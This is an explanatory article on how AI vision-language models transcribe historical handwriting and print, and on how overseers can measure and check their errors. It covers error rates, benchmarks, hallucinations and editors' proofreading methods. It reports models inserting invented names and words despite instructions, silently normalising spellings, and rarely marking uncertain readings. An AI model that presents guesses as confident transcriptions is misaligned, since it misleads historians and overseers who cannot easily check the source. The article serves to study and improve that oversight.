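# Checking AI research assistants that read handwritten and archival sources

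## What does an AI research assistant do with an archival page, and why is it hard to check?

An AI research assistant is software that takes a question or an instruction, finds relevant documents, reads them and returns an answer, a table or a report. Historians, economists and archivists now use these systems on old ledgers, court rolls, registers and letters, many of them handwritten. Turning an image of handwriting into machine-readable text is called handwritten text recognition (HTR); for print, the usual term is optical character recognition (OCR). Older recognition software typically finds the lines of text on a page and then converts each line into characters. Many newer systems rely on a vision-language model, an AI model that takes an image and written instructions and answers in text. Because such a model uses the surrounding words as well as the marks on the page, it can often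 read a smudged word that older software would garble, but it can also produce a word that is not on the page.

The overseer is the person or body responsible for the result, such as the archive that publishes the transcriptions or the historian who prints a figure taken from them. An overseer with a thousand ledgers cannot reread them all, which was the reason for using the assistant.

### From image to claim

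In an invented ledger of building accounts from an English country estate, a clerk has entered "Thos Weller mason 3 10 0" under March 1847. The figures are pounds, shillings and pence. A blot touches the left side of the 3.

The assistant starts with a photograph of the page, including the blot. It produces a transcription, "Thos Weller mason 8 10 0", in which the 8 looks as clear as every other character. It then uses the transcription to fill in a database record: Thomas Weller, mason, March 1847, 170 shillings, although the clerk paid out only 70. Finally, it uses this record and a few hundred others to write a claim, meaning a statement of fact that it presents as supported by the source: "In March 1847 the estate paid the mason Thomas Weller £8 10s., more than it paid any other craftsman." The highest-paid craftsman was actually a carpenter, who received £5.

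The assistant did everything after the misreading correctly. It expanded "Thos" properly, converted pounds to shillings accurately and ranked the payments in the right order for the numbers it had. A reviewer who checked the reasoning would find nothing wrong. The only remaining clue is that the clerk's total at the foot of the page is £5 lower than the sum of the database records, and only a person who adds up the column will notice it. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a set of test questions over U.S. Treasury documents, describes whatever is lost when a page becomes text as "the agent's reality for the rest of the task".

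Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *TreasuryQA Bench*, tested ten AI agents on something close to this path, but with printed pages instead of handwriting. Each agent had to find the right volume among 1,435 scanned Treasury publications, have the relevant pages converted to text, and reply with one figure. One question asked for a balance in the unemployment trust fund in June 1945. The answer is $6,679,298,407.45, but the 8 is so faint on the scan that it can pass for a 6. Of 30 attempts, 11 gave the right figure and 16 gave the figure with a 6 in place of the 8. Three different calculations from the table's other entries confirm the 8. Across the whole test, most failed attempts gave a wrong number rather than none, and a misread digit was the most common cause.

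The assistant can also make errors when it fills in the fields, even if it has read every character correctly. Dahl, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The American Medical Directory Panel*, extracted about 290,000 entries from two editions of a printed register of American physicians. The register gives the town only once, in a heading that may be in another column or on an earlier page. If the assistant misses a heading, it assigns every physician listed under it to the wrong town.

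### Counting the errors

Scoring a transcription requires something to score it against. Ground truth is a transcription, or a set of facts, that people have accepted as correct. The two standard measures count the corrections that would turn the machine's text into the ground truth by the shortest route:

CER = (S + I + D) / N

CER is the character error rate, S is the number of characters to substitute, I the number to insert, D the number to delete, and N the number of characters in the ground truth. OCR-D, an open-source project for recognising historical print, counts spaces as characters, which makes most hand calculations simpler. The word error rate (WER) uses the same formula with words in place of characters.

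Weller's line has 24 characters, spaces included, and six words. Suppose a rougher system had returned "Thomas Weler mason 8 10 0". Correcting it means deleting the "m" and the "a" from "Thomas", inserting an "l" in "Weler" and substituting a 3 for the 8. Those four corrections give a CER of 4/24, or 16.7%. Three of the six words are wrong, so the WER is 50%. The WER is normally several times higher than the CER because one wrong character makes the whole word count as wrong.

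| Machine's reading | Corrections | CER | WER | Payment in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Weler mason 8 10 0 | 4 | 16.7% | 50.0% | false |
| Thos Weller mason 8 10 0 | 1 | 4.2% | 16.7% | false |
| Thomas Weler mason 3 10 0 | 3 | 12.5% | 33.3% | true |

The reading with the lowest error rate gives the wrong payment, even though a reading with three times that rate gives the right one. Both measures count every character error equally, whether or not it changes the meaning. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, which covers records of the Uruguayan dictatorship. Models replaced one person's name with another's, and the CER barely changed.

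The rates also depend on choices that usually aren't reported with the headline figure. OCR-D's benchmarks divide by the corrections plus the correctly read characters, which lowers the first reading in the table from 16.7% to 15.4%. If the ground truth spells out abbreviations, "Thomas" becomes correct and the CER for the same output drops to 2/26, or 7.7%. *Handwritten Text Recognition* (Garrido-Munoz, Rios-Vila and Calvo-Zaragoza, 2025) points out that on whole pages, a system can read every word correctly and still score badly because it puts the words in a different order from the ground truth.

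### Why the errors go unnoticed

An AI research assistant's reading of an archival page can be hard to check because few people can read the page themselves. In *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked on the rolls of the medieval English royal courts, most of which are in heavily abbreviated Latin. Eleven million pages are online, and the team estimates that only a few dozen scholars can use them. Two specialists on the team needed at least an hour to transcribe a case of about fifteen lines, and another fifteen minutes to check it. The collection has at least 220 million lines. At a minute a line, three dozen specialists checking full time would need about fifty years.

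Even easier material can take a lot of time or money to transcribe by hand. Archivists in Venice spent two years transcribing some 55,000 names from eighteenth-century tax records, according to *Comparing human and machine performances in transcribing 18th century handwritten Venetian script* (Ares Oliveira and Kaplan, 2018). For the printed physicians' register, Dahl and colleagues' manual reference transcription cost €14.70 a page, while the processing charges for machine transcription were about €0.03 a page.

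Archival pages can be hard to access. The Uruguayan archive holds over three million pages, but the public release that Gardella and colleagues used contains 175 images, which reviewers chose so as to leave out sensitive personal information. Distance can also be an obstacle. Sanjurjo (2026), in *The Machine's Silences*, studies Havana prison registers from Glasgow.

Transcription errors are hard to catch when the wrong text is plausible. When the recognition software of Zhang and colleagues returned "tonmunti" for "commune", the reader saw that the word was nonsense and went back to the manuscript. The team worries more about a wrong word that fits the context, which "might escape notice". In four lines of a difficult case, using a language model to clean up the software's output reduced the errors from ten to four but increased the misleading ones from one to three. Researchers use the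 word hallucination for plausible text that the image does not support, as distinct from an ordinary misreading such as "c" for "e". Missing text is even harder to notice. The project behind *A machine-readable catalogue of the Tsiolkovsky papers* (2026) publishes only files that it has transcribed in full, because a partial transcription looks like a complete one. Misread numbers are hard to spot too, because a wrong digit doesn't look odd the way a misspelled name may.

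People who use the record usually don't see the original page. A historian who downloads the estate's accounts as a spreadsheet will cite the spreadsheet. If a chatbot later draws its answers from the same data, it will repeat the £8 10s. in the same tone as everything else. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) warns that non-expert users cannot see such errors.

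Other products of AI systems are easier to test. An overseer can run a computer program, and a bad one will often crash or fail a test. A reader can open a cited web page and look for the statement. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study of three AI systems that write research reports, traced mistakes of fact and citation to the component that made them. This tracing depends on sources whose wording is not in dispute. "Estate ledger, folio 41" looks like just as good a citation, but checking it may require a trip to the archive and some training in old handwriting. Running the assistant again doesn't help much either. Tambi and colleagues found that in 72 of the 700 pairings of agent and question, the agent gave the same wrong number on all three attempts.

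### Ground truth is also somebody's reading

Even if the overseer pays people to produce a ground truth, those people have to read the same blotted page, and they do not always agree.

*ATHAAR* (El Jamiy, Msalek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much expert readers differ. Two native Arabic speakers with expertise in medieval Arabic manuscripts practised on eight pages under a supervisor, then independently transcribed the same four pages (127 lines) of an astronomical treatise, following the same written guide. Their versions differed by a character error rate (CER) of 2.6% and a word error rate of 11.7%, or roughly one word in nine. The CER ranged from 1.6% on one manuscript to 4.5% on another. Conditions were favourable because the team had chosen pages of running text without tables or diagrams. Four pages is a small sample, and the figure should not be applied to other scripts. Still,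 if a machine's transcription differed from one expert's by 2.6%, it would be as close as the other expert's was, and the score alone could not separate the machine's mistakes from differences of opinion. Less experienced readers differ far more. Ares Oliveira and Kaplan paid Italian speakers to read the Venetian names, and the speakers' versions differed from the archivists' by an average of 10 to 13% of characters.

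Some of these disagreements have no recoverable right answer. El Jamiy and colleagues found digits whose shapes fit no standard set and are open to interpretation even for an expert. They also found words in which the scribe had left out the dots that distinguish one Arabic letter from another. Under their guidelines, transcribers mark illegible text as unreadable. They dropped one manuscript from the collection because 57% of its lines contained illegible text. That is sensible when building a test set, but it means that the published error rates describe the more legible part of what survives. Trained readers can disagree even about how legible a character is. *DDVR-Net* (2026), a study of damaged historical documents, reports that two annotators' legibility ratings had an agreement of 0.86, on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect.

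Transcription conventions also differ. Transcribers following the Arabic guide should copy exactly what the scribe wrote, without correcting or modernising it. *Handwritten Text Recognition from Crowdsourced Annotations* (Tarride, Faine and colleagues, 2023) describes the opposite policy for the council minutes of Belfort, France, where contributors were to correct spelling and expand abbreviations. Whether "Thos" should be transcribed as "Thomas" therefore depends on which convention applies.

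Two contributors and two recognition models transcribed one line from Belfort, and none of their four versions matches the one that Tarride and colleagues give as correct. The accepted version ends "7 Brumaire au 9", but one contributor and one model had "an 9", which would make the phrase a date in year 9 of the French Republican calendar. The clerk probably meant that date, and "n" and "u" look alike in many hands, so the ground truth for this line may well contain a misreading. It also keeps the spelling "Jeaugeage" (for *jaugeage*, gauging), although the project's rules asked contributors to correct spelling.

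Dahl and colleagues describe their results for a physicians' register as agreement rather than accuracy, because nobody knows the error rate of their manual transcription.

### What the overseer needs to find out

The overseer has a machine's reading of everything and, at best, a human reading of a small part. The overseer has to use these to work out how much of the output is wrong, where it is wrong, and whether the errors change the conclusion. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. An overseer who estimates that 2% of the payments in a ledger are wrong still does not know which ones. Even a complete list of bad entries would not settle whether they matter, because that depends on how the data will be used. The extra £5 in Weller's entry reverses a ranking of craftsmen but would barely change a total for the whole estate over ten years. An economic historian could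 ignore the misread digit in the Treasury table, an error of $2,000 in $6.7 billion, but an auditor would have to take it into account.

Repushko and Chepel (2026), in *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?*, measured this dependence. They introduced character errors at fixed rates into 63,846 published Greek texts, most of them from papyri, and tested how well small models still performed. The models kept on average 90% of their score at a CER of up to 20% when telling everyday documents from literary works, but only up to 3% when dating a text. Output from a real recognition system lowered scores less than artificial errors at the same rate, probably because real errors come in clusters and leave more of the text intact, so the true tolerances may be higher. The gap between the two tasks is more useful to an overseer than the exact tolerances, because it shows that judging whether a transcription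 is good enough requires knowing what it is for.

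## How well do AI systems read old handwriting, and where do they go wrong?

In one test on English letters and papers from around 1800, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a vision-language model from November 2025, reproduced about 96 of every 100 words exactly. In another test, on German administrative records from 1470 to 1805, its output needed more than one correction for every two characters. A single accuracy figure for AI is therefore of little use to someone overseeing work on a particular collection. The kinds of mistake vary less between tests than the error rates do, and they are a better guide to where to look for errors.

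### The record on English handwriting

Much of the evidence on English handwriting comes from the same fifty pages, which Humphries, Leddy and colleagues (2024) collected for *Unlocking the Archives*. The pages contain 9,911 words of letters, diary entries, memoranda and legal documents that 33 people wrote between 1761 and 1827. Most of the documents are about the North American fur trade. The team wanted images like those historians work with, so 13 are scans of black-and-white microfilm, 11 are snapshots from a phone or similar device, and some are blurry or badly lit.

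The team gives each system two scores. The strict score counts every difference from the ground-truth transcription. The lenient score ignores differences in capitals and punctuation, and in 2024 it also ignored corrections to the writer's spelling, such as "employed" for "employ'd". The best general AI model in 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.5, got about one word in six wrong on the strict score. It narrowly beat Transkribus, a handwriting-recognition platform popular with historians, which had no samples of these writers' handwriting to train on.

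Those results are now out of date. Humphries (2025), in *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson*, reports running Gemini 3 Pro ten times on the same pages.

| System | Test | Strict CER | Strict WER | Lenient CER | Lenient WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transkribus (Titan model) | 2024 | 8.0% | 19.7% | 6.6% | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 2024 | 7.3% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 8.9% |
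| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 4.28% | 9.03% | 2.53% | 4.38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | 1.67% | 4.42% | 0.69% | 1.33% |

The pages average about 200 words, so Gemini 3 Pro gets roughly nine words wrong per page on the strict count and between two and three on the lenient one. Humphries argues that the lenient figure matters more in practice, because 76% of the errors are ones such as a small "s" for a capital, a full stop for a comma, inconsistent formatting, or a reading of ambiguous or illegible text. Ignoring most of these seems fair for anyone who wants a searchable text. Errors on illegible text are odd to excuse, though, because someone checking the transcription would want to know whether the model marked the text as illegible or supplied a word.

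Names and numbers make up 6% of the errors. If that share applies to the strict word count, fifty pages would contain about 27 wrong names and numbers, or roughly one every two pages. For someone building a database of traders and dates, these errors would matter more than the punctuation errors.

The scores also depend on settings that most users never see. Humphries got the best results through Google's programming interface, with image resolution set to its highest level and "thinking" (text the model generates to work through a problem before it answers) set to its lowest. Scores at the lowest thinking setting were up to 75% better than at higher settings. Humphries warns that the consumer version of Gemini behaves very differently.

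Later tests are harder to compare with these. *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* (Humphries, 2026) reused the fifty pages and kept Gemini 3 Pro as the baseline. The model made 139 errors in 10,060 words, not counting capitalization and punctuation. A reader noted in a comment that Google had already shut down the preview version that produced those figures.

RISE, at the University of Basel, tests newer models on historical documents and publishes their scores on its own scale, where higher is better. On fifteenth-century German manuscripts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88.4 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 87.1. These scores combine several measures, so 88.4 does not mean a character error rate of 11.6%.

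Newer versions are not reliably better at this work. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 84.1 on the same manuscripts, below its predecessor. On Humphries's pages, the OpenAI model in the 2025 test had a strict character error rate of 16.81%, compared with 11.0% for GPT-4o a year earlier. An overseer who validates one model and then accepts an automatic upgrade no longer knows the system's error rate.

### Other languages, other scripts and specialised systems

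The widest recent comparison is by Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant (2026), in *METATR*, who work at TEKLIA, a French text-recognition company. They ran 16 systems on 453 images in 29 languages. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error rate on handwriting, at 28.5%. That average covers an enormous spread:

| Handwritten material | Gemini 3 Pro, CER |
|---|---|
| English pages from DIY History, a University of Iowa project | 4.3% |
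| French personal writings, 1914–1918 | 5.4% |
| Medieval Latin books of hours | 7.4% |
| Dutch ships' journals, 16th–18th centuries | 49.7% |
| German administrative records, 1470–1805 | 56.3% |

Error rates also vary within a single language. Another ten English pages in the same test, from a different collection that mixes print and handwriting, gave Gemini 3 Pro a CER of 23.3%. A reader of Humphries's 2025 article reported from experience that clear French, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese hands are transcribed extremely well, and that the difficulty of the handwriting determines the result. The best system also changes with the material. On the Dutch journals, Claude Opus 4.5 had a CER of 27.8%, a little over half of Gemini's.

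Some of the gap between these figures and Humphries's may come from differences in method. Boillet and colleagues gave most of the general models a single short instruction and left settings at their defaults, and they ran Gemini with extended thinking on. If Humphries is right about thinking, this made Gemini look worse than it needed to, but they also ignored capitalization, which should have made it look better.

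Specialised systems can still be useful, but their accuracy figures need careful interpretation. Humphries puts Transkribus at a character error rate of around 3%, with wide variation, after a user supplies dozens of transcribed sample pages. Transcribing those samples makes sense for a thousand pages in one clerk's hand but is hardly worthwhile for a box of letters from fifty people.

Prokop (2026), in *Introducing Text Titan II*, announced a new general Transkribus model with character error rates (CERs) about 47% lower than the first Text Titan. This figure comes from the vendor's internal test set of 2,016 pages, sampled to resemble what its customers upload. Transkribus had earlier reported, also from its own tests, CERs of 11.5% for English, 7.2% for Dutch and 8.6% for German with an intermediate version. The 11.5% is not directly comparable with Gemini's 1.67%, because the two figures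 come from different pages. The original Titan model, which the vendor says was less accurate than the intermediate one, had a CER of 8.0% on the fur-trade pages, which suggests that those pages are easier than the vendor's.

An independent specialised model shows the same dependence on familiar material. In *CHURRO*, Semnani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model on nearly 100,000 historical pages from 155 collections. They measured similarity (one minus the number of edits divided by the length of the longer text), and their model scored 70.1% on handwriting, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 63.6%. But the test pages came from the same collections as the training pages. In Boillet and colleagues' later test, which also drew heavily on those collections, the small model's CER on handwriting was 58.1%, about twice that of the newer Gemini. All the systems that Semnani and colleagues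 tried did badly on handwritten Sanskrit and Khmer. Even choosing the best output for each page afterwards gave similarities of only 26.1% for Sanskrit and 32.9% for Khmer.

### Good pages and ruined pages

A further problem with averages is clearest in the Uruguayan study. Gardella and colleagues ran 18 configurations (17 systems, one of them in two modes) on 175 pages from the Berrutti archive, the microfilmed records of the dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. Most of the pages are typewritten, often with handwritten notes, so the study is better evidence about damaged images than about difficult handwriting. The scans contain only pure black and pure white, with noise, scanning defects and overlapping marks.

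Four of the systems were older OCR programs, ten were vision-language models built for documents, and three were general-purpose vision-language models. Because the archive was sensitive, the team used only software it could run on its own machines, which ruled out Gemini, Claude and GPT.

| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, reasoning mode | general vision-language model | 1.72% | 11.17% |
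| Surya-OCR | document vision-language model | 4.00% | 8.87% |
| DocTR | older OCR | 5.74% | 10.23% |
| Tesseract | older OCR | 11.86% | 20.92% |

Qwen 3.6 ranks first of the 18 by median error rate, which is the rate on the middle page when all 175 are ordered from best to worst. By mean error rate, it ranks behind DocTR, a program of the older kind. The rankings differ because Qwen fails badly on a small group of pages. If it transcribed 159 pages with a CER of 2% and failed completely on the other 16, at 100%, its median would be 2% but its mean would be about 11%.

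It can take even fewer pages than that, because CER has no upper limit. If a system keeps producing text after the page has ended, every extra character counts as an insertion. In an extreme case from El Jamiy and colleagues' study of Arabic manuscripts, a scribe had stretched a pen stroke to fill out a line, and Gemini 3 Flash, a faster relative of Gemini 3 Pro, returned 4,037 characters where the line had 11. That one line raised the CER for its whole group of pages from 18.9% to 74.3%.

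An overseer can use the median to estimate the error on a typical page, and the mean to get some idea of the error overall. The difference between them is a sign that some pages need a completely different kind of attention, but neither number shows which ones.

Gardella and colleagues then read through the transcriptions and sorted the errors into four kinds. The most basic is missing text. A model may skip the beginning, end or part of the middle of a page, or it may start correctly and then repeat the same few characters, often where the typist had filled a form with long rows of dots. A simple program can find the repetition, but a skipped paragraph leaves nothing in the output to search for, although it sharply raises the CER when there is a ground truth for comparison.

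Normalization means replacing the spelling, punctuation or capitals on the page with more usual ones. Qwen 3.6 silently corrected one typist's *avejas* but left another mistake, *permamentes* (for *permanentes*), unchanged. Researchers studying the writers' spelling therefore can't rely on the system either to preserve mistakes or to correct them. Correction can also involve interpretation, since *avejas*, out of context, could be a slip for *abejas* (bees) or *ovejas* (sheep).

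The other two kinds of error are more dangerous. In one region of a page with no recoverable text, several models produced plausible words, despite instructions to invent nothing and to mark unreadable text. The words differed between models, which is good evidence that they did not come from the image. Some models also added names to lists of people, even where the typing was clear. Investigators use the archive to trace victims of state violence, so an extra name in a list is among the most serious transcription errors.

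The fourth kind of error changes the meaning. The model replaces one person or country with another but leaves the rest of the sentence intact. The sentence still makes sense because the replacement belongs to the same category as the original. In most of these cases, the image was legible.

### Why names, numbers and odd spellings are most at risk

A vision-language model produces text a piece at a time, and each piece depends on the image and on the words before it. Where the image is unclear, the model's training on ordinary language has more influence on the result. Bayes' rule gives a rough picture of the trade-off:

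P(text | image) ∝ P(image | text) × P(text)

The probability of a reading, given the image, is proportional to how well the ink fits that reading multiplied by how common the reading is in that kind of text. The model doesn't calculate the two factors separately, but the rule shows when the result will go wrong.

In an example from Humphries's follow-up, a writer spelled the animal "Mooss", and the transcription has "Moose". Suppose the ink favours "Mooss" by 20 to 1, while ordinary English favours "Moose" by 1,000 to 1. Combining the two gives odds of 50 to 1 for the wrong reading, even though the ink is reasonably clear. The same arithmetic applies to a rare surname that resembles a common one. Humphries found that 61% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors moved the text towards something statistically more likely than what was on the page, though the model preserved old spellings and capitals about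 99% of the time.

AI systems misread numbers for nearly the opposite reason. In English, 1765 is no more likely than 1766, so context can't help a system read a badly formed digit unless the page is from a journal with dates in sequence.

This account does not explain every error. The swapped names that Gardella and colleagues found came mostly from clear images, where the writing should have been enough to identify the name. Perhaps a familiar name outweighed the written one, as with "Mooss", or perhaps the model's output became less tied to the image as it generated text. Their study can't distinguish between these explanations.

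*Gemini as Transcriber?* (2026) reports how Gemini 3 Pro performed on some letters of US presidents Taylor and Fillmore, in a trial by the director of the project that edits them. The model correctly read nearly every word of a notoriously bad hand. In another letter, it misread an important, oddly spelled word, taking "Vetos" for "Votes" in a sentence about presidents rejecting bills.

Correcting "Votes" to "Vetos" takes two substitutions. In a letter of 2,000 characters, that is a CER of 0.1%, far better than any average in the tables above. But in an invented sentence such as "I hope for more Vetos on bills like this," the misreading turns an opponent of the bills into a supporter. The original writer's spelling probably contributed to the error, since the usual plural is "vetoes" and "Votes" is a much more common word. The same editor found that the model had trouble with punctuation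 and with words written over other words, and that it seldom indicated when a reading was uncertain.

Unfamiliar subject matter can have the same effect as unfamiliar spelling. *Mid-C20th Yiddish HTR* describes using Gemini 3 Pro, one line at a time, on a Yiddish letter from the 1940s. The first five lines, which are greetings and family news, had character error rates between 0 and 17%. When the letter moved on to a locksmith's workshop, the model misread a Russian-derived word for lathes as a common Yiddish verb meaning "receive", and a milling machine as a threshing machine. It made these errors even though its instructions were to prioritize the written marks over grammar and to correct nothing.

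These errors went away when the author added that the text described a locksmith's workshop. The error rates deserve little weight because they come from one letter and Gemini calculated them itself, but the substitutions are still instructive. Adding context may also create a risk, because a model that finds lathes when told about a workshop might also find them in a letter that mentions none.

### Measuring the loss of old spelling

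Some users study the spelling itself. A linguist dating a change in Russian spelling, for example, needs the letters the printer used, and character error rate (CER) is a poor measure of whether a system preserved them. Levchenko (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, proposes two additional measures and tests them with 12 models on 1,029 pages from Russian books of the second half of the eighteenth century. The books are printed, but the measures would work equally well for handwriting.

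The Historical Character Preservation Rate (HCPR) is the share of letters typical of the period, such as ѣ, that survive in the transcription. If a page has 1,000 characters, 40 of them period letters, and a system modernises all 40 but gets everything else right, its character error rate (CER) is only 4% but its HCPR is zero. The gaps measured in real systems were smaller but still large. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a CER of 3.36% overall and an error rate of 9.83% on the period letters. The older Gemini 2.0 had rates of 6.14% and 32%.

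The Archaic Insertion Rate (AIR) measures the reverse fault, which Levchenko had not expected. Peter the Great's reform of Russian type in the early eighteenth century had removed some medieval letters, but several models put them back. GPT-4o did so in 59% of files. Levchenko calls this "over-historicization" and suspects that the models learned from a mix of old Russian texts without any indication of their dates, so they insert old letters from any period when a text looks old.

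Models tend to produce text that is likely for the kind of page they appear to be reading, so they can introduce false archaic spellings as easily as modern ones. Old-fashioned spelling in a transcription is therefore not a reliable sign of faithful copying. Adapting the measures to another collection requires a list of that collection's characteristic letters and, by Levchenko's estimate, a trial on 10 to 20 pages.

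### Do the systems still invent text?

Humphries reports that Gemini 3 Pro produced no hallucinations in ten runs over the fifty fur-trade pages. The follow-up confirmed this and concluded that models no longer invent sentences and paragraphs, or do so at most once in 10,000 words. Gardella and colleagues, however, found invented words and names in transcriptions of a 175-page collection. Both results came from recent models, and an overseer needs to know which result to expect.

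The disagreement is partly about what counts as a hallucination. Humphries counts only insertions or replacements "not derived from the text", and treats 20 wrong words, such as "these" for "those", as spelling errors. Gardella and colleagues also count plausible text that contradicts the image. "Votes" for "Vetos" could be classed as either a spelling error or a hallucination. But the extra names in the Uruguayan lists are hallucinations under either definition, so the difference in definitions doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

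How often a system hallucinates probably depends a good deal on the choice of model. The best evidence comes from Semnani and colleagues, who compared a small general model before and after training it on historical pages. In a sample of 50 outputs, 36% had major hallucinations before the training and none did afterward. The languages and the condition of the images were the same in both tests. Before the training, the model's output for one eighteenth-century Dutch letter that it could not read included the Dutch for "This is a letter." Boillet and colleagues also looked for hallucinations, though on only five documents. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had none, GPT-5.1 had one, and DeepSeek-OCR had two.

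Using a leading model does not guarantee an accurate reading. Gemini 3 Pro, the model Humphries tested, wrongly put a threshing machine in the Yiddish letter. Another reader of Humphries's 2025 article, who prefers Gemini to the alternatives, had seen it skip whole lines and substitute words.

Image quality only partly explains the invented text. About a quarter of the fur-trade pages are also microfilm scans, and Gemini 3 Pro invented nothing on them. The Uruguayan scans seem worse, and patches with no recoverable text are an obvious trigger for invention, but several of the added names appeared where the typing was clear.

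Spanish is an even weaker explanation for the errors, since models are trained on a great deal of it. Surya, one of the Uruguayan systems, tended to read unclear letters as English words, so language has some effect on some models. Yiddish trade vocabulary is a more plausible source of errors than Spanish office prose.

The contents of the pages may matter as much as any of these. Lists of names give a model little context for predicting the next entry, and dotted lines on forms trigger repeated text. The fur-trade set, by contrast, is mostly continuous prose. An obvious test would be to run Gemini 3 Pro on the Uruguayan pages, which are public. Until someone does, the most reasonable conclusion is that better models invent much less text, and that unreadable patches, lists and specialised vocabulary are still places to check for invented text.

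Humphries also seems too confident in the limit of one in 10,000 words. These failures occur on particular pages, and the sample has only fifty pages. Running it ten times adds no new ones. If one page in fifty in a collection caused an invented passage, a random sample of fifty would include none of these pages 36% of the time.

### What public test sets leave out

Anyone can download the images and transcriptions in a public test set, including the companies that train models, and a model can partly reproduce a transcription it has already seen. Humphries and colleagues ran into this problem in 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a safeguard that stopped it when its output matched training material, and it stopped on nearly every document they tried from well-known online collections at McGill, Harvard and the University of Michigan. When they did get scores on such pages, the error rates were far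 lower than on unpublished ones.

The safeguard occasionally wrongly flagged one of the team's own unpublished documents, a Montreal notarial record whose legal formulas resembled those on a website. Still, an overseer should assume that a model will do worse on documents from an unopened archive box than on those from a famous collection.

Keeping the pages private stops models from training on them, but it also stops anyone outside the team from rerunning the fur-trade test or looking for mistakes in its ground truth. Levchenko kept her scans offline until the models were trained, but recognises that publishing them will spoil them for future tests. Boillet and colleagues plan to make some pages public and hold others back for official scoring.

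The reference transcriptions used to score these systems also contain errors. Semnani and colleagues found problems in 16 of their source datasets, and even after a clean-up, 2 of 50 sampled transcriptions left out part of the page. One of the 16 was the set of Dutch ships' journals, where the original transcribers had omitted text in the top margins. Boillet and colleagues used pages from the same set. If their reference transcriptions still lack that text, a system that reads it correctly is marked wrong, and some of Gemini's 49.7% error rate comes from the transcriptions.

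Semnani and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to suggest corrections to the ground truth, and reviewed those suggestions, before scoring Gemini 2.5 Pro against it. This might have raised the model's score slightly. Careful work can keep errors in the ground truth rare. When a second reader checked 500 lines of Levchenko's ground truth, the two readers agreed on 99.93% of characters. But as systems approach error rates below 1%, mistakes in the ground truth account for a growing share of the measured error.

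Test sets leave out other pages besides illegible ones. Semnani and colleagues removed pages with very little text, such as title pages and chapter dividers. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but a real collection has many nearly empty pages, and if an AI system invents a sentence on one of them, it may be the only sentence in the transcription.

Even the right test on the right pages may not predict how a model will perform next time. Levchenko had several models transcribe the same 20 documents every day for a week. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 96% of words correct with a standard deviation of under 4 percentage points, while Claude 3.5 averaged 83% with a standard deviation of nearly 26. RISE lists two recent runs of Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same set of typed and handwritten company minutes, with scores of 92.04 and 25.39. Differences in the instructions or answer format could explain the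 gap.

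## How do documentary editors produce a text they can vouch for?

Scholars who publish historical manuscripts had to vouch for their transcriptions long before AI. Documentary editors turn letters, diaries and official papers into texts that readers can use as evidence in place of the originals. In *What Is Documentary Editing?*, the introduction to *A Guide to Documentary Editing*, Kline and Perdue distinguish this from critical editing, in which a scholar compares several corrupted copies of a work to reconstruct what its author wrote. A documentary editor usually starts from one surviving document and tries to preserve as much of its evidentiary value as possible.

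The first volume of Julian Boyd's edition of Thomas Jefferson's papers, published in 1950, set the pattern for modern American editions. Historians welcomed it, partly because a reliable printed text saved them from travelling to archives or reading scratched microfilm. It also gave them little reason to look at the manuscripts. According to Kline and Perdue, for more than 25 years reviewers almost never asked about the standards behind such texts, and the few people who compared the printed texts with their sources were mostly editors themselves. The director of the project that edits the letters of presidents Taylor and Fillmore expects readers to rely on these editions for a century or more (*Gemini as Transcriber?*). Readers are unlikely to catch errors that editors miss, so editors have had to build checking into their own work.

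### How editors check a transcription

Editors begin with a transcription that is as literal as possible, even when they plan to modernise the published version. *Transcribing the Source Text*, a chapter of Kline and Perdue's *A Guide to Documentary Editing*, explains that without a literal starting point, editors could not show afterwards what they had changed. A literal transcription also leaves decisions about changes to the senior editors, since junior staff often do the typing. Transcribers therefore switch off features such as AutoCorrect and type a special code wherever they cannot read something, so that an editor can search for those places. The project also keeps a copy of the proofread transcription from before anyone corrects the author's spelling or punctuation.

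Editors mainly check a transcription by reading aloud in pairs. One person, preferably the senior editor, reads from the manuscript, including every punctuation mark and, where old spelling matters, every letter. The other follows along in the transcription. As Kline and Perdue explain in *From Transcriptions to Editorial Texts*, the chapter of *A Guide to Documentary Editing* on proofreading, this keeps the transcriber's interpretation from influencing the person reading the manuscript. In the invented estate ledger, someone who has just seen "8 10 0" in the transcription will probably see an 8 under the blot. Someone who has looked only at the ledger may read out "three, ten, nothing", and the two then examine the figure together.

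In visual collation, a single editor instead compares the two texts by eye, with a ruler under the current line in each. This requires half as many people, but the editor has to remember the words while looking back and forth, and can easily skip a line. Kline and Perdue think reading aloud protects better against error, especially for handwriting, and tires the eyes less. They base this on editors' experience, not on counts of the errors each method missed.

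Kline and Perdue suggest using a tape recorder when a project can't get two people into a room at the same time. One person reads the manuscript aloud onto tape, and others check the transcription against the recording when they have time. Kline and Perdue call these sessions "semi-independent", presumably because everyone who uses the tape depends on the same person's reading of the manuscript.

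Editors often work from a photograph or scan, but ideally they should also check the transcription against the original document, since faded ink, for example, may be legible only under ultraviolet light. If they cannot see the originals, they should say so in the edition's introduction. A vision-language model has only the image, so rereading it cannot recover a pen stroke that the scan has lost.

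Kline and Perdue want at least one proofreading against the source to happen as late as possible before publication. They consider a check made straight after transcription markedly less accurate than one made weeks or months later, because editors get better at reading a hand as they work through a collection, and because research for the footnotes often explains a puzzling word. For example, in the handwriting of the birth-control campaigner Margaret Sanger, every word beginning with "th" seems to have a capital letter. Her editors worked out which capitals she intended by comparing her handwriting with letters she had typed. Anyone who proofread her handwritten letters before then could have approved many false capitals.

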